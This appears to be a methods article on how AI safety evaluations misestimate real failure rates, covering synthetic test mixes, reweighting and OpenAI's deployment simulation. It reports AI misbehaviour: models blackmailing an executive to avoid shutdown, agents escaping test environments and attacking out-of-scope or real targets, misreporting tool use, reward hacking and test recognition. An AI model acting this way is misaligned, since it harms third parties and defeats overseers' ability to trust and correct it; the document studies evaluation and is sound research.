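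Requiring several verdicts to agree works best when their errors are independent. If the grader in the worked example ran three times with independent errors, all three verdicts would flag a harmless run only once in a billion times, but sensitivity would fall to 73%. Repeated runs of one model, however, tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and colleagues had judges score the same transcripts five times and found that Claude models almost never changed their scores, so repeating such a judge would filter out few of its errors. Some of the new instructions also require the failure to dominate the response, so a single instance no longer counts. This effectively raises the threshold, so the rates before and after the change are rates of different events.

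Changes to the grader can also go unnoticed. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to a judge model lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day. Anyone who tracks a rate over time should therefore record the exact version of the judge and its instructions and, whenever either changes, score the same runs with both the old and new versions.

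## How synthetic inputs with rare combinations of properties distort the estimate

Even with a flawless grader, a test gives the wrong rate if its inputs differ too much from those of real use. In tests of dangerous or unusual behaviour, people usually invent the distribution of inputs behind an exceedance probability. They think of properties that an input might have and combine them, or have a language model do so. The combinations that cause most of the failures can be orders of magnitude more or less common in this test distribution than in the deployment distribution, which is the mix of inputs the system receives in real use.

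### Why test writers cross properties

Requests to an AI agent can differ in whether the user states a harmful purpose, whether the request contains much technical detail, whether the agent has tools such as an email account, and whether something puts pressure on the agent, such as a threat to replace it. To learn which of these properties matter, test writers often cross them by writing inputs for every combination. Four yes-or-no properties give 16 combinations, and four properties with three levels each give 81.

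Synthetic inputs make rare combinations easier to test. If a combination occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, finding 100 examples means searching about 100,000 real conversations, whereas a test writer can write 100 directly. Crossing properties also separates causes. If technical detail and tool access nearly always occurred together in real use, real conversations could hardly show which of the two leads to failures.

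Some testers also want conditions that ordinary users never meet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models 122 times on simulated computer networks to measure their hacking ability. It gave them access to the open internet, as a capable human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. These conditions are useful because a model that fails under them probably lacks the ability.

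An average over the whole set of test inputs, the suite, is misleading when read as a rate for real use. In real conversations, some properties tend to occur together and others tend not to. People who announce a harmful purpose probably seldom write in expert detail, while expert detail and tool access probably go together, because programmers use coding agents. A crossed suite instead includes every combination equally often. If each of the four properties occurs independently in 10% of real conversations, all four occur together in 1 real conversation in 10,000 but in 1 of every 16 test inputs, which is 625 times as often.

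### The rate as a sum over combinations

The overall failure rate, where a failure is any run that reaches the threshold, is

R = Σ w_c × r_c,

summed over all combinations c of properties. Here w_c is the share of inputs that have combination c, and r_c is the failure rate on those inputs. Each r_c is a conditional rate, so it carries no information about how common such inputs are. A good suite can measure the r_c well. The w_c in a crossed suite, however, are whatever its writer chose.

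Consider two properties, A and B (unrelated to systems A and B in the earlier example). Property A occurs in 10% of real conversations, B in 5%, and the two together in 0.1%. The system fails 20% of the time when both are present and 0.01% of the time otherwise. One test writer builds a suite in which inputs with both properties, only A, only B, and neither each make up 25% of the total. Another includes each property at its real frequency but draws the two independently, so they occur together in 10% × 5% = 0.5% of inputs.

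| Combination | Failure rate | Share in real use | Share in equal-parts suite | Share in independent suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20% | 0.1% | 25% | 0.5% |
| A only | 0.01% | 9.9% | 25% | 9.5% |
| B only | 0.01% | 4.9% | 25% | 4.5% |
| Neither | 0.01% | 85.1% | 25% | 85.5% |
| Overall failure rate | | 0.03% | 5.0% | 0.11% |

The real rate is 0.001 × 0.20 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.03%. The equal-parts suite gives 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.0001, or about 5.0%, which is 167 times too high. The independent suite gives 0.005 × 0.20 + 0.995 × 0.0001, or about 0.11%, still 3.7 times too high.

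The independent suite is the more misleading of the two because it looks representative. Each property has the same share as in real use, so checking the properties one at a time would not reveal the error in the joint distribution, which is how often properties occur together.

The independent suite can also underestimate the real rate. Suppose A and B occur together in 4% of real conversations instead of 0.1%, while their separate shares stay at 10% and 5%. The real rate is then 0.04 × 0.20 + 0.96 × 0.0001, or about 0.81%. The independent suite still gives 0.11%, which is about 7 times too low. Given only the separate shares, A and B could occur together in anywhere from 0% to 5% of conversations, and the real rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1.0%.

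A little algebra shows when the joint distribution matters. Let a and b be the shares of inputs with A and with B, and q the share with both. Let r₀ be the failure rate with neither property, r_A and r_B the rates with only one, and r_AB the rate with both. Then

R = r₀ + a(r_A − r₀) + b(r_B − r₀) + q(r_AB − r_A − r_B + r₀).

If a suite has the right a and b but a different joint share q′, its error is

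(q′ − q) × (r_AB − r_A − r_B + r₀).

The second factor is the interaction between the properties. It measures how far the failure rate with both exceeds what one would expect from adding their separate effects. In the example it is 0.1999, and 0.004 × 0.1999 gives the error of 0.08 percentage points. Without an interaction, matching each property's share is enough. If A alone adds 2 percentage points to the failure rate, B alone adds 3 and both together add 5, the joint share makes no difference. (The equal-parts suite could still go wrong, because it has the wrong a and b as well.)

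Interactions are probably common in tests of serious outcomes, which often require several conditions at once. An agent can't send a damaging email without an email account, however much pressure it is under. Even effects that look independent can interact in this sense. If properties A and B each multiply the failure rate by ten, a rate of 0.01% rises to 0.1% with either one and to 1% with both. Adding the separate effects would predict only 0.19%.

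The wrong mix of inputs can mislead developers as well as readers. Suppose they train the model until it fails no more often on inputs with both properties than on other inputs. The failure rate on the equal-parts suite falls 500-fold, from 5.0% to 0.01%, but the real rate falls only threefold, from 0.03% to 0.01%. Or suppose they compare the original model with another that fails on 10% of inputs with both properties and 0.05% of other inputs. The other model looks better on the equal-parts suite, at 2.5% against 5.0%, but it fails twice as often in real use, at 0.06% against 0.03%.

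### Invented candidates and invented traffic

Political scientists have studied this problem in conjoint experiments, where respondents see pairs of invented profiles, such as election candidates, and choose the one they prefer. The researcher picks each profile's attributes at random and estimates the effect of changing one attribute, such as the candidate's sex, averaged over all the others. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai report that 88% of the conjoint articles they reviewed in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 used uniform draws for every attribute, which makes all profiles equally likely.

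De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of candidates. Two thirds of the Republican profiles were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, but among 296 real Republican legislators, one was pro-choice and two were neutral. In the original analysis, being a woman made almost no difference to a candidate for Congress (−0.09 percentage points). When the profiles were weighted to resemble actual members of Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats, both of which the uniform mix had concealed. The weighting changed little for presidential candidates, because their sex hardly interacted with their other attributes.

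Their formula for the bias has the same structure as the one above. For each profile, it multiplies an interaction by the difference between the profile's real and experimental shares. They add that deleting absurd profiles, such as doctors without a college degree, does not solve the problem, because the remaining mix can still be far from the real one. Removing only the impossible conversations from a test suite can leave the same problem.

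When researchers know how common each attribute is but not how attributes combine, de la Cuesta and colleagues suggest drawing each one independently according to its real share, as in the independent suite. This works for a conjoint study, which estimates the effect of one attribute, as long as no three attributes interact, because that effect then depends on the other attributes one at a time. Evaluators estimating failure rates need a stricter condition, since an interaction between just two properties is enough to distort an overall rate, as the A-and-B example shows.

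The survey platform in *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographic design, still draws every attribute uniformly and independently, which sometimes produces a pair in which one profile is better in every respect. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) finds that effects in conjoint experiments can be larger than in the real world or even have the opposite sign, though some attributes behave consistently. The corresponding error in an AI test is in the r_c. A system may respond differently to an artificial input than to a real one with the same listed properties, and using the correct shares would not fix this error.

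Engineers who test automated driving in simulation also have to combine properties, though theirs are mostly continuous. A common scenario is the cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead. Its parameters include the automated car's speed, the gap in front of it and the difference in speed between the two cars. On real roads, drivers tend to leave longer gaps at higher speeds. A car covers a 10-metre gap in 1.2 seconds at 30 km/h but in less than 0.3 seconds at 130 km/h. A simulation that draws speed and gap independently, each from its own realistic distribution, will pair city gaps with motorway speeds and overstate the collision rate.

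Independent draws can also make driving look too safe. Ice and darkness are both more common in winter, so they coincide more often than their yearly shares would suggest, and a simulation that draws them independently will contain too few icy nights. Other combinations hardly test the car because no driver, human or automated, could brake in time. For example, if the gap is 5 metres and the cars are closing at 20 metres per second, they will collide in a quarter of a second. Counting such runs as failures raises the rate for every system and gives engineers little information about any of them.

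### Measured gaps in AI tests

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied a chatbot for students at Warsaw University of Technology that uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes answers from pages found by a search component. Kucia and Gawlik compared 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook had generated from the faculty's documents with 322 questions that 89 students gave in a survey. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and drew on 165 sources. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words. Those with an identifiable source drew on only 53 sources, and a quarter of those questions concerned the academic calendar.

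Depending on its configuration, the search component put the right source among its first five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' questions. The generated set therefore understated the failure rate by a factor of between 2.6 and 4.5. This comparison excludes the 49% of students' questions that no single page could answer, often because they needed live or personal information. The generated set contained no such questions, so it could not show how the chatbot handles them.

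Giving each topic its real share would not have closed the gap. The gap remained after Kucia and Gawlik controlled for topic, and it went in the same direction in six of the seven largest topics that the two sets had in common. Questions on the same topic still differed in length and wording, and those differences probably mattered. A sum over combinations of properties can therefore be wrong if the list of properties leaves out one that affects the result.

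Kucia and Gawlik also report that the ranking of configurations reversed. A hybrid of keyword and meaning-based search led on the generated questions but scored 52.7% (87 of 165) on the students' questions, against 54.5% (90 of 165) for meaning-based search alone in the same database. That is a difference of only three questions, so the stronger finding is that the hybrid lost its lead of almost five percentage points, even though it took 1.7 times as long per question. Always returning the five most requested pages would also have scored 54.5% on the students' questions. Those questions came from a survey, which isn't live use either, and Kucia and Gawlik suspect that people write more tersely in a survey than they would to a chatbot.

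In one study, language models recommended nonexistent software packages more often in response to synthetic prompts than to real ones. An attacker can register the name of such a package and put malware there. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming prompts each. Half came from the question site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half. Across all the models, nonexistent packages made up 2.28% and 3.10% of the packages named in answers to the two Stack Overflow subsets, and 4.79% and 5.44% in answers to the two synthetic subsets.

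Every model did worse on the synthesised prompts, but by such different amounts that their ranking changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rates of the five on the Stack Overflow subsets (1.52% and 1.82%). It tied for the highest rate on one synthesised subset (5.37%) and had the highest on the other (6.28%). Its overall rate, 5.02%, was also the highest.

That overall rate also depends on the unit of exposure. Churilov counts failures per package named, not per prompt, so prompts whose answers name more packages get more weight. Half of the prompts were synthesised, but GPT-5.4-mini's four rates can average to 5.02% only if answers to those prompts contained more than 70% of the packages it named. The model also refused or returned nothing usable on nearly a third of the prompts, so its remaining answers may be unrepresentative.

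Neither half is a sample of what programmers ask their assistants, so rates on the human-written questions need not be lower bounds for real use, although Churilov concludes that they are. If most real requests concern well-known packages, the real rate could be lower than the rate on either half. Churilov does note that the measured rates might be too low because the models may have seen these prompts in training.

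A synthetic test might still show which model is best even if its rates are wrong. Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, checked this for road debris detection, using 76 real drone images and 200 synthetic ones that an image generator had produced from real video frames. Four models ranked in the same order on both sets. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was first in all 10,000 resamplings of each set, but the order of the other three was not statistically settled.

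All four models had a lower F1 on the synthetic images, by 0.076 to 0.205. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found. The mix of errors also changed. The model Rex-Omni found about as much debris per image as before, but its false alarms rose from 1.9 to 10.2 per image. A buyer could have used the synthetic images to choose Gemini, but not to estimate how many false alarms an operator would face.

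The detectors' ranking did not hold for traffic objects, such as cars and pedestrians. All four detectors scored higher on 446 synthetic images than on 1,610 real ones from the public VisDrone collection, but the detector that ranked first on the real images ranked last on the synthetic ones. Three of the six pairwise comparisons reversed. Part of the reversal may be chance, because the scores on real images were close together, between 18 and 21 out of 100, and Zhi and colleagues give no confidence intervals for them.

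Zhi and colleagues also compared the synthetic images with real ones of the same kinds of scene and found that the mix of properties differed greatly. Pedestrians appear in 81% of the real images of illegal parking and in none of the synthetic ones. In three of the five kinds of scene, about 1% or fewer of the synthetic objects were as small as the smallest quarter of the real objects. The researchers do not claim that these differences caused the change in order, and their data could not establish it.

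### The dispute over contrived scenarios

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several developers worked as email agents at a fictional company. A model could learn from the company's emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Several leading models blackmailed him in most runs. Anthropic described the scenario as artificial and said it knew of no such case in real use.

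Critics call such scenarios contrived, and the sum over combinations helps make this objection precise. The scenario needs a threat to the model, a damaging secret, the ability to send email and no easy legitimate way out, with the threat and the secret involving the same person. Few real uses will have all of these, so w_c is tiny and the high blackmail rate is almost no evidence of how often blackmail occurs. Critics can add that test writers often revise a scenario until the behaviour appears. A scenario selected this way will tend to have one of the highest failure rates of those the writers could have used. A model may also recognise the set-up as a test or a story and play along.

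Defenders reply that they are testing whether the behaviour is possible. If a developer believes that training has ruled out blackmail, a single valid counterexample refutes that belief, however rare the scenario. Rare combinations also occur when use is heavy enough. At 100 million conversations a day, the volume Sharma and colleagues assumed in their calculation, a combination found in 1 of 10 million conversations would occur ten times a day. Malicious users can also create rare combinations on purpose.

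Both arguments seem right, because they concern different claims. The tests support the claim that these models will blackmail someone under some conditions, but not any estimate of how often they do so in actual use. A headline that gives the percentage without the conditions will suggest such an estimate.

Several incidents in 2026 strengthened the defenders' case that models can act this way outside fiction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes two. In July, AI agents broke out of an internal OpenAI security test and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations after a configuration error left a test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic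 models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar incident at AISI, in which models took 19 actions against real third parties during tests, and the researchers were unsure how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

The harm in these cases was real or nearly so, but the testers had created the conditions for it. They had given the agents a hacking task, and AISI had also connected them to the internet and switched off the classifiers. That combination is rare among ordinary customers but fairly common among professional AI testers. The shares w_c therefore depend on whose use the report covers. A laboratory needs different weights to estimate the risk from its own testing than to estimate the risk to its customers.

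### Opposite rankings for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI published the results of its pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model. It used simulations to test whether the model would attack software outside the scope of its assignment. Help Net Security reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The test used no live systems, and the classifiers were off.

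These rates are conditional on an agent doing a security task in an environment with out-of-scope targets and without OpenAI's usual filters. They also depend on how the test handled requests for permission. Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. In real use, a person might have said no, or nobody might have answered. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state the permitted scope more clearly, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on out-of-scope targets. AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have been aware of the simulation.

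Ordinary customers use Astra with its safeguards on, and this test did not measure the attack rate under those conditions, so 29.2% is not the share of users who will see an attack. However, AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt the behaviour outside a simulation, partly because of the earlier incidents.

OpenAI's own test ranked the models in the opposite order. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an evaluation based on the Hugging Face incident that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and tests whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

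The two results need not conflict, since they come from different scenarios. Suppose, for illustration, that a share u of real tasks resembled AISI's scenario and a share v resembled OpenAI's, that neither model failed on anything else, and that the two kinds of failure were equally bad. Astra's overall failure rate would be 0.292u, and Sol's would be 0.063u + 0.48v. Astra would be the worse model only if 0.229u were greater than 0.48v, so tasks like AISI's would have to be more than about twice as common as tasks like OpenAI's. Neither test measures how common these tasks are in real use.

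OpenAI also ran a simulation much closer to ordinary work, based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is better evidence about everyday use at OpenAI than either scope test, but it is weak evidence about rare situations. If a dangerous combination occurs in 1 task in 100,000, there is a 58% chance that 54,000 tasks contain no example of it. The LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects strongly to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from numbers on mundane tasks. The objection is sound for the tail of the distribution, because a low average over ordinary inputs is compatible with a high failure rate on inputs that the sample hardly contains.

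Even a 100% success rate depends on the test conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later AISI test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models' safeguards were off, no security staff were watching, one standard Windows protection was disabled, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

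He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so the differences between the test and real networks could make the measured rates too high or too low. The two Astra models' 100% could overestimate their rate on real networks but not underestimate it. Sol's 0% can only be an underestimate, and because many organisations have weaker defences than Zero Energy, it does not show that Sol poses no threat to them.

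## Tying test inputs to real use

Taking test inputs from real use is the surest way to give every combination of properties its real share. Testers who can't do that can reweight a synthetic suite if they know the real shares. If they don't, they can check whether the synthetic inputs look like real ones, but inputs that look real can still give a rate far too high or too low.

### Replaying real conversations

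OpenAI's Deployment Simulation tests an unreleased model by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix). They then replace the old model's answer with a reply from the new model, the candidate. A grader model labels the reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. If OpenAI releases the candidate, the same graders label its real traffic, so anyone with access can compare the forecast with the outcome.

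The prefixes preserve how often features occur together in real use. If users in distress seldom ask for technical detail, prefixes that combine the two will be equally rare in the simulation, and evaluators don't have to think of the combination beforehand. But the candidate model writes only one reply per prefix, so the simulation can't show how a user would have reacted or where the conversation would have gone. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

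The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 series models, from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded employees, enterprise customers, programmers using the API and all conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining ChatGPT use. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which eleven concern content, such as harassment, and nine concern misaligned conduct, such as making up the result of a tool. The unit of exposure is one assistant turn, meaning one reply, and they give rates per 100,000 turns.

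For GPT-5.4, the team filed its forecasts in a public register on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic, filed revised forecasts on 20 April and first looked at the outcomes on 21 April. The team made the revised forecasts after the release but before seeing the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models are retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI reports results on this set in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Models fail far more often on these prompts than in ordinary use, and the ratio varies widely by category. GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of the challenging prompts about sexual content, about 60 times its rate in real use of 110 per 100,000 turns. For violent content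 it failed on 16.9%, more than 1,200 times its rate in real use. To forecast real rates from these results, the team had to fit a separate conversion for each category, using the records of three earlier models.

In 13 cases where both methods applied, a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). However, three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right in 9 and Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation's successes on extremism rest on very few events. Its forecast for GPT-5.4 rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, which, given the team's smoothing, would be a rise from one event to two in 200,000 turns.

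Across 60 pairs of category and model, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. This overstates how good the forecasts were, because some categories are always a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation with real rates, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 if GPT-5.2's rates are used instead.

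Williams and colleagues had registered a test of whether the simulation would forecast better than this assumption that rates stay the same. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the test did not support an overall gain. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8. That comparison favours the simulation because it selects cases in which the old rate was badly wrong, and nobody knows before the release which cases those will be. Against Challenging Prompts, the simulation scored better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The team does not treat this as confirmatory because it corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

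OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, but accuracy varied between categories. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools in 198 of every 100,000 turns, up from 65 for GPT-5.2, and the real figure was 207. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Chance can't explain a gap of that size, because 200,000 turns would contain about 70 cases at the real rate but only about three at the forecast rate.

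Simulation has a clearer advantage over old rates for misbehaviour that the old model did not show, because the old rates don't cover it. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release and had a model search the replies for unfamiliar problems, and it found calculator hacking. This is limited evidence that the search would find other new behaviours, because it is a single example of a fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight.

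### Environment errors and prefix errors

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one or because users' conversations have changed since the old model's time. Write r(X → Y) for the rate when model X answers prefixes from model Y's traffic. For GPT-5.4, forecast from GPT-5.2's traffic, the total error splits into two factors:

real rate / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [real rate / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)].

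The first factor compares GPT-5.4's real replies with its simulated replies to its own users, which isolates the effect of the environment. The second measures the effect of changing only the prefixes. The two factors can cancel partly or completely. For example, a factor of 2 and a factor of 1/2 cancel completely.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that sampled the model's replies differently from ChatGPT's own software. They have since corrected this. The prefixes contributed little error, which is encouraging, but this result comes from successive models in one series with similar features. A release with a major new tool could change users' requests much more.

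Traffic also drifts while a model is in use. In the median category, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than it did from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time. This suggests drawing prefixes from the most recent weeks. The study drew them from a longer period.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares two simulations to deal with environment errors. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both answered prefixes from GPT-5.5's traffic, so a bias that multiplies both rates by the same factor cancels in their ratio. The comparison predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. OpenAI reports changes significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

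OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5's simulated rates with its real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Some such errors are only noise. If the true rates are equal and the two samples contain k₁ and k₂ events, about 90% of observed ratios will differ from 1 by a factor of no more than

exp(1.645 × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂)).

This is 2.1 with 10 events in each sample and 1.26 with 100. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were larger than noise would explain.

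The card doesn't evaluate the forecasts OpenAI had published for GPT-5.5, because the company had since changed its simulation too much to compare them fairly with the real rates. Developers who want checkable forecasts need to keep the old graders and software running until the outcomes are known, even if they have better ones by then.

### Whether the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently. According to OpenAI, this has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways, using GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. One monitor checked for reasoning in which the model said it was being evaluated, and another for any reasoning about how someone would oversee or grade it. The table compares real and simulated traffic with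 two groups of synthetic tests, one for scheming (covertly working against the developer) and one for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

| Share of transcripts | Real traffic | Simulation | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Model mentions being evaluated | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Model reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

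The judge also recognised 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from four capability tests. It seemed to rely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Its mistakes on real traffic mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

On all three measures, the simulation came out slightly below real traffic. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and that simulations without imitated tools contain fewer of these surprises. If so, the simulation's figures are lower partly because it is less realistic.

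### Events too rare to appear

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI says that its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Even that limit is optimistic, because a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no behaviour that occurs at that rate. OpenAI therefore presents the method as a complement to red-teaming, in which people or models deliberately try to provoke failures.

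Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample riskier prefixes more often and then correct for the oversampling. This would get more information from the same number of runs, but it can't reveal a failure that depends on a kind of input nobody has sent yet.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether they could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to publication. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real traffic.

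The WildChat rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones. In Williams and colleagues' related analysis of three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The model with the lower WildChat rate also had the lower real rate in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat is therefore useful for a first impression of which failures are common, but it is weak evidence for choosing between two similar models.

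WildChat did worst in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as misreporting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors there were about 37 times those in the other categories. The size of that figure is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they give for all eight kinds of misalignment, six of which are the agentic ones. Still, one would expect larger errors in the agentic categories, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages and 3% consist only of a greeting.

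Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, and grading some categories depends on it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0 for misalignment but roughly tripled it for concealed uncertainty.

### Reweighting a synthetic suite

If testers have a synthetic suite and know the real share of each combination, they can correct the mix after the runs. Survey researchers call this post-stratification and use it when, for example, a poll has reached too many pensioners. The estimate is

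R = Σ w_c × k_c / n_c,

where w_c is the real share of combination c and k_c is the number of failures in its n_c runs.

Take properties A and B from the earlier example, with 250 runs for each of the four combinations.

| Combination | Runs | Failures | Real share | Contribution to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 250 | 50 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| A only | 250 | 0 | 9.9% | 0 |
| B only | 250 | 0 | 4.9% | 0 |
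| Neither | 250 | 0 | 85.1% | 0 |

The plain failure rate is 5%, and the weighted estimate is 0.02%. The true rate in that example is 0.03%, so weighting removes nearly all of the error. A random sample of 1,000 real inputs would contain, on average, only one input with both properties and would have a 74% chance of showing no failures.

The usual standard error greatly understates the remaining uncertainty. At 95% confidence, zero failures in 250 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.2%. If inputs with neither property failed at that rate, the overall rate would be about 1.0%, or 50 times the estimate. A single failure among those 250 runs would raise the estimate from 0.02% to 0.36%. The standard error doesn't reflect this because a combination with no observed failures adds zero to it. The resulting interval, from 0.015% to 0.025%, excludes the true rate.

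The crossed suite measures the rare combination much better than the common ones. Bringing the upper limit for ordinary inputs down to 0.02%, the amount the rare combination contributes, would take about 15,000 ordinary runs without a failure. A tester who wants an overall rate should therefore spend most of the runs on ordinary inputs.

A quick check on the weights is the effective sample size,

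n_eff = (Σ gᵢ)² / Σ gᵢ²,

where gᵢ is the weight of run i, its combination's real share divided by its share of the suite. It estimates how many equally weighted runs would give the same precision. For the suite above it is about 340. If the suite had 970 runs with both properties and only 10 of each other kind, it would be about 14. The formula assumes that scores vary equally in every combination, which isn't true of rare failures, so a high value does not guarantee a good estimate. A low value is a reliable warning.

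Weighting cannot correct for inputs that are missing from the suite. If 2% of real use has no counterpart in the suite, the true rate could be up to 2 percentage points above the estimate. In this example, that difference is 100 times the estimate. The generated questions for the Warsaw student chatbot had such a gap in coverage. A report should state what share of real use the suite covers and apply the estimate only to that share.

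The shares in real use are also estimates. If 10 of 10,000 logged conversations have both properties, the 95% interval for their share runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the contribution of 0.02% could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.04%. A labeller that wrongly assigns both properties to 1 conversation in 1,000 would double the estimated share. With many properties, most combinations will have no logged examples, and the tester has to merge some of them.

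Sometimes evaluators know only how common each feature is in real use, not how often features occur together. Weighting the equal-parts suite to match only those separate shares would give it the same faulty mix as the suite that draws each feature independently.

Weighting also can't help when synthetic and real inputs with the same listed properties fail at different rates, as they did in the Warsaw study. If testers have a few real examples of a combination of properties, they can run them alongside the synthetic ones and compare the results.

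### Checking plausibility

Testers with some logs, but too few for weighting, can compare how often properties occur together in synthetic and real inputs. One labeller annotates the synthetic inputs and a sample of real ones. For each set, the testers then divide the share of inputs with both properties by the product of the separate shares. In the example, this ratio is 0.1% / (10% × 5%) = 0.2 in real use and 1 in the independent suite. The check can therefore detect a suite that has the right share of each property but combines them at the wrong rate. For ordinary chat, the real sample can come from WildChat, but for agents it usually has to come from private logs.

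Test inputs can match real use on how often each pair of properties occurs and still get larger combinations wrong. Suppose three properties each occur in half of all inputs and each pair in a quarter. All three could then occur together in anywhere from 0% to 25% of inputs. The fictional blackmail scenario needed at least four conditions at once, so checking pairs would reveal little about how common it is. The comparison also works only if someone has listed the right properties. For a pair that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a tester needs about 30,000 logged conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example.

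A discriminator, a model that classifies material as real or synthetic, doesn't need a list of properties. Williams and colleagues used one to check simulated tools for coding agents. These agents may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so a second model generated the tools' responses. It had access to the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

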